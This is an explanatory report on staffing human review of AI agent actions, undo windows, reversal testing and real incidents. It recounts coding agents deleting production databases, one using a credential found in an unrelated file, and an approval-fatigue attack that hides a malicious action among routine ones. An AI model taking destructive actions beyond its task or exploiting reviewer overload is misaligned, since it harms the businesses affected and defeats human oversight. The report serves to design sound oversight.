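Suppose 400 of the shop's 2,000 daily actions need a decision, and each decision takes four minutes. A reviewer with six working hours, or 360 minutes, can make 90 decisions a day. The shop needs 400 ÷ 90, or about 4.4 reviewers, so it has to employ five.

With only four people, the team decides 360 actions a day and leaves 40 for the next day. Together they finish one action a minute, so each action in the backlog adds a minute to the wait.

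| End of day | Actions waiting | Working time before a new action gets its turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 minutes |
| 3 | 120 | 2 hours |
| 6 | 240 | 4 hours |
| 9 | 360 | 6 hours, a full working day |

Suppose an action can be undone for only one day. Early on, a reviewer reaches it in time. If the team works through the queue in order, an action that arrives at the end of day nine is reviewed a day later, just as the undo window closes, and actions that arrive after that are reviewed too late. The reviewers still decide 360 cases a day, so a manager who tracks only that number would not notice that the shop can no longer undo the actions they reject.

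Working on the newest actions first avoids this collapse. The team then decides 360 in time and misses 40, or 10%. The team would do better still to choose which 40 to miss, for example by skipping refunds under $5.

Five reviewers can handle 450 actions at four minutes each, so one absence brings the shortage back. At five minutes each they can handle only 360, and at eight minutes the shop needs nine reviewers. Careful review may well take that long. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it.

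In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) advise setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long actions have been waiting for review. If the load gets too high, the organisation should add reviewers, slow the system down or pause low-priority agents. A shop with four reviewers could stay within their capacity by slowing its agents from 2,000 actions a day to 1,800, as long as the mix of actions stays the same. Reid and colleagues also want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent and roll back its work, because otherwise they can approve actions but can't really intervene.

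The deadline should fall before the undo window closes, because a reversal takes time. For a one-day window, the shop might alert a second reviewer after 12 hours and require a decision by hour 18. AWS likewise recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or a safe default applies.

### When nobody decides

What counts as a safe default depends on whether the effect is held or already out.

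| | If silence means rejection | If silence means ratification |
|---|---|---|
| Refund still held | The shop discards the request, and an honest customer gets nothing | The shop pays although nobody has looked |
| Refund already paid | The shop charges the customer's card although nobody has looked | The customer keeps the money |

If nobody decides on a held action in time, AWS describes the safe fallback as "typically blocking the operation". Blocking a refund is sensible, provided the shop treats the missed decision as its own failure and reopens the case. If 90% of held refunds are correct, automatic rejection turns away nine customers with valid claims for every mistaken payment it prevents.

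Treating silence as ratification also makes a queue of held actions easier to attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. In a simulation by Turan, an attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. It never succeeded when the system sent only 26%, though a longer stream of harmless actions eventually defeated that policy too. If a shop pays whenever time runs out, an attacker could succeed without tiring the reviewer, by making the queue too long to review before the deadline.

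Once the agent has carried out an action, such as a refund, it is better to let it stand if nobody reviews it by the deadline. Treating silence as rejection would make the harness charge a customer's card because a manager was on holiday. The harness should record the case as "expired, not reviewed" rather than "ratified", or the shop will count its unread cases as evidence that the agent is reliable. The manager can still ask the customer for the money later if the photograph turns out to show the wrong lamp.

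The customer needs to know which default applies, so a message about a held refund could give the shop's deadline for deciding and the outcome if the shop misses it. The shop could also borrow from the UNIDROIT Principles and let a customer who has waited too long demand an answer within, say, two days. If the answer is no, someone other than the first reviewer should hear any objection. If the shop can reverse an effect only once, as with a sale of the last replacement lamp, it should keep the old option open until the time for objecting has passed.

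### Reviewing before the action or after it

Only a decision made before release can stop an email or a payment that nobody can get back. This is the main argument for approval in advance, and it holds even though people make mistakes. How well approval works depends heavily on the conditions. Yan's participants blocked about 60% of excessive actions when they had 18 to consider, and volunteers with well-organised evidence refused about three-quarters of unsafe requests. The testers who met a dangerous command in a stream of routine prompts refused it 13.6% of the time. These studies used different tasks, so comparing their figures doesn't isolate the effect of any one condition, but the results fit the view that approval requests should be rare and well explained.

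The argument for reviewing afterwards is that the agent doesn't have to stop and the reviewer can judge a finished result. Experienced users seem to prefer something like it. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many mistakes they overlooked.

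The laboratory evidence is less encouraging. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people readily noticed a faulty result when a test visibly failed, but missed most defects that gave no such signal. A mistaken refund gives no signal either, because the payment goes through and the customer is happy. Later review therefore works best if something points to the doubtful cases, such as a mismatch between the photograph and the order.

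*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests logging low-risk steps and checking them afterwards, but previewing or approving high-impact actions first. For provisional actions, the choice also depends on how long the review queue is. If reviewers need two days to reach a case, an action that can be reversed for only one day is effectively irreversible, and the shop should hold it for approval.

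People may also take more care when they judge several held effects together as one proposal. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of that difference must come from taste, since someone can dislike a safe plan, but it suggests that people read plans before answering.

### Reviewing everything or a sample

The 1,600 daily actions that don't need a decision still deserve some attention. Five reviewers have time for 50 of them a day. If 2% of these actions are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 50 includes at least one is

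1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

Over five days, with 250 actions sampled, the chance of sampling at least one mistake rises above 99%. So sampling will soon reveal that the agent has a problem, if the reviewers recognise mistakes. But it will correct very few of them, because about 32 of the 1,600 actions are wrong each day and the sample contains one of those on average.

Sampling therefore suits actions where a single error does little harm and the shop mainly needs to find patterns of errors. Where each error does serious harm, a person should review every case, though they may still miss some. If 40 of the 400 reviewed actions are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of them, as in the first group of Yan's experiment, 16 errors still get through every day.

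A shop can measure its own catch rate by putting known mistakes into the queue and counting how many its reviewers find, as Reid and colleagues recommend. They suggest using invented cases, or past cases whose correct outcome someone has taken enough time to establish. Giving each of five reviewers two such cases a day would take 40 minutes a day in total. The harness has to mark these cases so that approving one never releases real money.

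Planted mistakes may not keep reviewers alert for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will soon require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. Providers must also enable that person to stay aware of automation bias.

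This duty has not yet taken effect. The European Commission proposed postponing human oversight along with other duties, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, and the final amendment is now in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. The original date was 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the rules apply from August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

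An agent that rejects job applicants would normally count as high-risk, unlike one that refunds lamps, and overriding a rejection may not reverse its effect. If a recruiter changes "reject" back to "interview" in the company's records a week later, someone else may already have taken the job. Article 14 sets no review deadline or staffing level that would prevent this, so the employer would have to hold the rejection until a recruiter had reviewed it.

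## Where reversal fails, and how to test for it

An employer who tries to reverse an agent's action too late will find little help in the research. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, only 27 offer any way to roll something back. That count includes ways to restore an agent's own notes or undo a half-finished task, and ways to undo an effect outside the agent are even rarer. Common tests of agents check whether an action was correct, but not whether anyone could have undone a wrong one. Most of the evidence on failed reversals therefore comes from small experiments and public accidents.

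### Information that someone has seen

Restoring a backup has no effect on what people have already read. Suppose the shop's agent puts a spreadsheet of customers' addresses in a folder that anyone with the link can open. The manager can close the folder, but a visitor may have kept a copy. A leaked password is less of a problem because the shop can change it, which prevents further use but doesn't undo anything someone has already done with it.

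If the folder has a reliable log of visits, the shop can check whether anyone looked, and if no one did, closing the folder puts everything back as it was. The shop has no such check for an email attachment, so an agent that has to send a document should send a link to a file on the shop's own system. The manager can withdraw the link until the recipient opens it.

Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments did not test for this problem, because they used local test files and databases that no outsider could see. Their results cover only the easier task of restoring data.

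### Changes that other people have made since

Their first experiment tested what happens to a colleague's work when someone undoes an agent's edit to a file. They used four versions of a text file, with different characters and line endings, and three methods of recovery. The first method restores the whole saved original. The second restores it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version, then removes the agent's changes and keeps everyone else's.

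| Later edit by a colleague | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In a separate paragraph | Colleague's edit lost | File left alone for a person to decide | Agent's edit removed, colleague's edit kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's edit lost | File left alone for a person to decide | File left alone for a person to decide |

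The results were the same for all four files. Restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight cases where there was any. When the saved copy was missing, the harness blocked the agent's edit. Because the four files were nearly identical, these results show how each method behaves but not how often it would fail in an office.

A three-way merge also compares lines of text, not their meaning. Suppose an agent wrongly changes the returns period in the shop's policy from 30 days to 60, and a colleague then adds "customers have two months to decide" in another paragraph. Undoing the agent's change with a merge would restore the 30 days but keep the colleague's sentence, so the policy would contradict itself. Someone should read the merged file before the shop uses it.

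Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in Git and in SQLite, a small database program. They ran six tools in 16 situations, with two sets of test data for each. In one situation, an agent created a database table and a colleague added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action deleted the table, and the colleague's row with it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so the reversal would have passed a test that only compared the database with its original state.

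When a contributor had added a commit after the agent's, Git's usual command for undoing the latest commit removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file stayed on the disk. A simple guard prevented this by checking whether the agent's commit was still the latest and leaving the decision to a person if it wasn't.

Reversing a change to a single database row worked better. The researchers saved the old value and used a command that restored it only if the row still held the agent's value. This worked when nobody else had changed anything and when a colleague had changed a different row. When a colleague had changed the same row, the command left the colleague's value in place.

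### Reversals that leave something behind

Even when nobody else is involved, the documented way to undo an action may not restore exactly the earlier state. When the agent created an SQLite table that numbers its rows automatically, deleting the table left behind an empty internal table that SQLite uses for counting, which few people would mind. A more annoying case involved Git's staging area, where a programmer collects the changes for the next commit. If the programmer had staged an early version of a file and then kept editing, and the agent cleared the staging area, adding the file again staged the newer version and did not bring back the early one. The usual undo command also loses Git's merge markers.

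An agent that controls a web browser can lose a person's unsaved writing by closing a tab. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages in three browsers, closed the tab and used the browser's own command to reopen it.

| How the page kept the draft | Chromium and Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Full draft | Nothing |
| Plain text box, saved for the current session only | Full draft | Nothing |
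| Plain text box, saved after every change | Full draft | Full draft |
| Plain text box, saved after the first edit only | Full draft | First edit only |
| Editor with formatting, nothing saved | Nothing | Nothing |

When they typed the page's address into a new tab instead, no browser brought back a draft that the page hadn't saved. Restarting Chromium or Firefox also lost the unsaved drafts. The researchers ran Safari differently from the other two, so its worse results may not be due to the browser alone. But the same request to close a tab can be harmless or permanent depending on the page, the browser and how the person tries to get the page back. A harness that lets an agent close tabs should copy any text in them first.

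When a payment is reversed, the loss that remains is usually money or goodwill. A customer who has to repay $180 may shop elsewhere next time. The customer can also dispute the new charge through their bank, so it may not be final.

### PocketOS and the backups that seemed to be gone

An action can also remove the copies that someone would need to reverse it. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. According to Crane, who founded PocketOS, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the hosting company Railway. Crane says the deletion took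 nine seconds.

The agent found the access token it needed in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups with it, so both disappeared. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old.

Railway had an undo window, but it didn't cover the agent's request. According to the company's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, someone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a program that sent the same request to Railway's API deleted the volume immediately.

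Railway's staff already knew about this difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer describes deleting the wrong volume through the same interface on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour undo period applied only to the website. Testing the undo on the website would therefore not have shown a developer whether the agent's deletions could be reversed.

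News reports differ on how much data PocketOS recovered, largely because they relied on statements from different days. Crane wrote the long post on Saturday, more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. By then, PocketOS had restored the three-month-old backup. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* says the company was still working from that backup, with large gaps. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that customers "temporarily lost access" to their records, but also quotes Crane as saying that three months of reservations were gone.

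Both companies later said the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a 27 April post by Crane announcing the recovery, and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Abdelwahab also writes that PocketOS has all its data. In Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), Crane says Railway's chief executive restored the data within 30 minutes of stepping in. Those 30 minutes cover only the last step, since PocketOS had been without its current data for roughly two days.

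According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps off-site copies of customers' data for disaster recovery, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. It isn't clear whether the restored data came from the off-site copies or the ordinary backups. Either way, the reversal depended on copies that PocketOS didn't know about and couldn't reach without Railway's help. By Waghmare and Sufi's test, the deletion was therefore hard to recover from at best, even though nothing was lost in the end.

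The two companies also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including one limited to a single project, but concedes that Railway's website didn't make it clear which to choose.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote a "confession" listing the rules it had broken, which many reports quoted. The agent wrote this text afterwards in response to a question, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The request itself, the token's permissions and the missing undo window are better evidence of what went wrong.

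### Systems and people that have already reacted

The PocketOS data came back, but much of the harm was already done. On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

The restored backup was old, so it lacked the businesses that had joined PocketOS in the previous three months, but Stripe, which handled the payments, kept billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to sort out. The later recovery presumably made that easier, but PocketOS would then have had to combine the recovered database with everything people had entered since Friday.

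The shop could have a smaller version of this problem. If the manager restores the lamp order to "delivered" after the warehouse has posted a replacement, the order record will be right but the customer will still have two lamps. The harness should keep a list of every system that reads the order, so that whoever reverses the change knows which other systems to check.

### What happened in later cases

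Railway now also delays deletions through its programming interface by 48 hours, and delays deleting the backups. These delays apply when a whole volume is deleted, but not when data inside it is. In docrocket-mad's later forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had deleted all the tables in a live database and asked for the same help that PocketOS got. The reply was that Railway couldn't undo a command run inside a database unless the customer had made backups. The safeguards hadn't applied because the volume itself was still there. The customer was left trying to rebuild the data from the database's log of changes.

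Another agent destroyed a database in July 2026, according to a developer's Reddit post described in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026). The agent, Claude Opus 5, was working on a personal website and had direct access to the site's live database. It ran a command from Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, that compares two versions of a structure. The command needs a disposable database, which Prisma empties first, and the agent gave it the address of the live one.

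The command reset all 22 tables, erasing users, reviews and almost 130 catalogue entries. Prisma rebuilt the structure from outdated files, so two tables disappeared. Backups and other sources held only part of the data, and the developer had to rebuild the site and refill the database. The command might have been harmless with any other address. Its name, "migrate diff", suggests that it only compares things, so a rule that classified commands by name would have let it run.

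In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* covered a case in which the agent's role is disputed. Sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent with access to a production server had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead of AI. The programme director said the backup system had failed. The raw footage survived, so the team could re-edit the season, but it lost months of earlier work. Whether or not an agent deleted the files, trying to restore from the backup beforehand might have revealed the fault.

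### When the undo window has closed

Some payments have no undo window. One example is a transfer over Fedwire, which US banks use for large and urgent payments. Under the rules in the Federal Reserve's *Fedwire Funds Transfer System* (2014), a payment becomes final and irrevocable when the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank's account or sends that bank the payment order, whichever comes first. The Federal Reserve's current service page, *Fedwire Funds Service*, also describes settlement as "immediate, final and irrevocable".

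A court can still order a recipient to return money, for example if the sender was insolvent and the payment unlawfully favoured one creditor. The Federal Reserve treats the return as a new payment, and the original transfer stays final. Similarly, anyone who sends a wire by mistake has to ask for the money back.

FBI figures give some idea of how often that works. In 2025, the bureau's process for freezing fraudulent domestic transfers handled 3,574 cases with losses of $833.0 million, an average of about $233,000. Banks froze $507.0 million, or 61%. A company that pays the wrong supplier might do better, because the criminals in these cases had every reason to move the money quickly. But frozen money hasn't yet been returned, and victims who never entered the process aren't counted, so these figures don't justify treating a wire as reversible.

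Card refunds are harder to plan for, because Stripe doesn't publish its cancellation window and the harness therefore can't calculate a deadline. A shop that has refunded the wrong person also has no right to dispute the refund the way a cardholder can dispute a charge through their bank. The shop should plan as if it can't cancel a card refund and can recover the money only through a new charge.

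### When to hold an action instead of reversing it

A shop can compare the cost of holding every action with the cost of reversing the wrong ones. Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are wrong and reviewers catch them all. A successful reversal costs $15 in staff time and fees, and a failed one costs $2,000. Holding an action for review costs $3, mostly because customers have to wait.

Let *p* be the share of actions that are wrong, *d* the share of those that reviewers catch, and *r* the chance that a reversal succeeds. Let *c* be the cost of a successful reversal, *f* the cost of a failed one and *h* the cost of holding one action. If the agent acts first, reversals cost on average

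*p* × *d* × [*r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *f*]

per action. Holding costs *h* per action, whether or not the action is wrong. The review itself costs the same either way, and so do the errors that reviewers miss, so both drop out of the comparison. Acting first is cheaper when

*r* > (*f* − *h* / (*p* × *d*)) / (*f* − *c*).

In the example, this is (2,000 − 3/0.02) / (2,000 − 15) = 1,850 / 1,985, or about 93.2%. If 95% of reversals succeed, acting first costs about $2.29 per action, which is cheaper than holding. If only 90% succeed, it costs $4.27, and holding is cheaper.

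| Change to the example | Share of reversals that must succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 93.2% |
| Reviewers catch 80% of errors | 91.3% |
| 1% of actions are wrong | 85.6% |
| 5% of actions are wrong | 97.7% |
| A failed reversal costs $200 | 27.0% |
| A failed reversal costs $19,900 | 99.3% |

The threshold falls when reviewers miss more errors because holding an action for review still costs $3 but stops fewer mistakes. Reversal is no more reliable than before. The last row uses the median Fedwire payment in 2013. No company is likely to recover 99.3% of mistaken wires, so companies should hold wires for review.

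The formula assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors before and after the agent acts, which nobody has established. Its result is very sensitive to this assumption. If reviewers would catch every error in a held action but only 80% once the action has gone through, and each missed error costs $2,000, acting first would cost at least 0.02 × (0.8 × $15 + 0.2 × $2,000) = $8.24 per action, even if every reversal worked. If reviewers instead catch more errors afterward because the result is easier to judge, the difference favors acting first.

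In the example, holding is always at least as cheap if it costs 30 cents or less per action (0.02 × $15). Deletions often meet this condition because nobody is waiting for the data to disappear. Railway's 48-hour delay is this kind of hold, and it would have cost PocketOS almost nothing.

Money is also a poor measure of some failures. If the agent sends a customer's medical details to a stranger, the shop can estimate the fine and legal fees, but the customer bears most of the harm. The shop should hold that message regardless of the formula's result.

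### Rehearsing a reversal

The success rate *r* is the number that a developer is least likely to know. One way to estimate it is to reverse test actions under conditions like those in which real reversals go wrong. Waghmare and Sufi's experiments are a useful start. They included edits that colleagues made before a reversal began, but not changes made during one, and they didn't test crashes, expired backups or lost permissions.

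Before each rehearsal, the tester writes down the expected result, which must include that the agent's mistake is gone and that any legitimate later change is still there. For the lamp order, the rehearsals might look like this.

| Rehearsal | What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated later change | Adds a note to the order before the manager rejects the return | The old status comes back and the note stays |
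| Conflicting later change | Sets the status to "replacement sent" before the manager decides | The harness leaves the status alone and shows the manager both values |
| Change during the reversal | Saves a new status just after the harness has checked the old one | The harness detects the new status and stops |
| Lost reply | Lets the test payment service charge $180 but blocks its reply | The customer pays once |
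| Crash halfway | Stops the harness after the correction email and before the charge | After a restart, the harness carries on without sending a second email |
| Late decision | Rejects one action shortly before the undo window closes and another just after | The reversal in time finishes, and the late one goes to a person marked as expired |
| Deleted backup | Tries to delete the saved copies with the agent's own credentials | The deletion fails |
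| Full restore | Rebuilds the order database on an empty machine from the saved copies alone | The orders are complete and the shop's programs can use them |

The tester should send each request the same way the agent would, with the same credentials. On Railway, testing through the website would have given the wrong answer. The lost-reply test uses the same fault as UndoBench but introduces it during the reversal. UndoBench introduces it during the original action, where a duplicate would charge the customer twice.

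To test the late decision, the tester should create the refund several days beforehand and leave it alone, so that cards, permissions and idempotency keys have time to expire as they would in practice. Test versions of payment services may not copy the real undo window, so the shop should also make a few small refunds to a staff member's own card and try to cancel them.

These late rehearsals also show how long a reversal takes to finish after the manager clicks. If the slowest takes three hours because a staff member has to log in to the payment company's website, a decision made one hour before the window closes is too late. With a one-day window, the decision deadline at hour 18 would leave three hours to spare.

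A few successful reversals don't prove much. To show with 95% confidence that more than 93.2% of reversals succeed, a shop needs 43 successes in a row, because 0.932⁴³ is just under 5%. If one reversal fails, it needs 68 attempts in total. The attempts should vary as real cases do, since running one script 43 times mostly shows that its result is repeatable. The shop also has to repeat the rehearsals when a supplier changes its rules. Railway, for example, changed its rules within days of the PocketOS deletion.

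### Tracking reversals in daily use

Rehearsals can't reproduce everything that customers and suppliers do, so the shop should also count the outcomes of real rejections. The count should include wrong actions that reviewers find after the undo window has closed, which are easy to leave out. Suppose reviewers find 40 wrong actions in a month. Staff reverse 36, two reversals fail, and the undo window has already closed on the other two. The success rate is 94.7% (36/38) if the shop counts only attempted reversals, which is above the threshold of 93.2%, but 90% if it counts all 40, which is below the threshold. The shop should use 90% in the formula, because an expired case costs it as much as a failed reversal. With only 40 cases, either rate could be inaccurate, so the shop should collect more months of data before it changes its policy.

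For each failure, the record should give the type of action, its age when the manager rejected it and the step that went wrong. If most failures are refunds more than a day old, the shop needs faster reviews. If failures are spread evenly across ages, the compensating action probably needs fixing. Reversals still marked "unfinished" don't count as successes.

Expired cases also need a separate count. Those that nobody reviewed aren't among the 40, because nobody knows how many of them were wrong. If their number is rising, the success rate may look steady while more mistakes become permanent.

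The shop should also measure how often its reviewers disagree, by giving two of them the same sample of cases without showing either the other's answer. The plain percentage of agreement is misleading when reviewers approve nearly everything. Suppose each rejects five cases out of 100, but only one case is on both lists. They agree on 92 cases, which sounds good. Yet two people who each picked five cases at random would agree on about 90.5. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

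κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Waghmare and Sufi didn't calculate it for their registry because they had only one reviewer. The shop's kappa of 0.16 means its reversals depend heavily on which manager opens the case, and some customers will have to pay back refunds that another manager would have let them keep. If most of the disagreements involve photographs that show only part of the lamp, the shop can ask those customers for a second picture before anyone decides.
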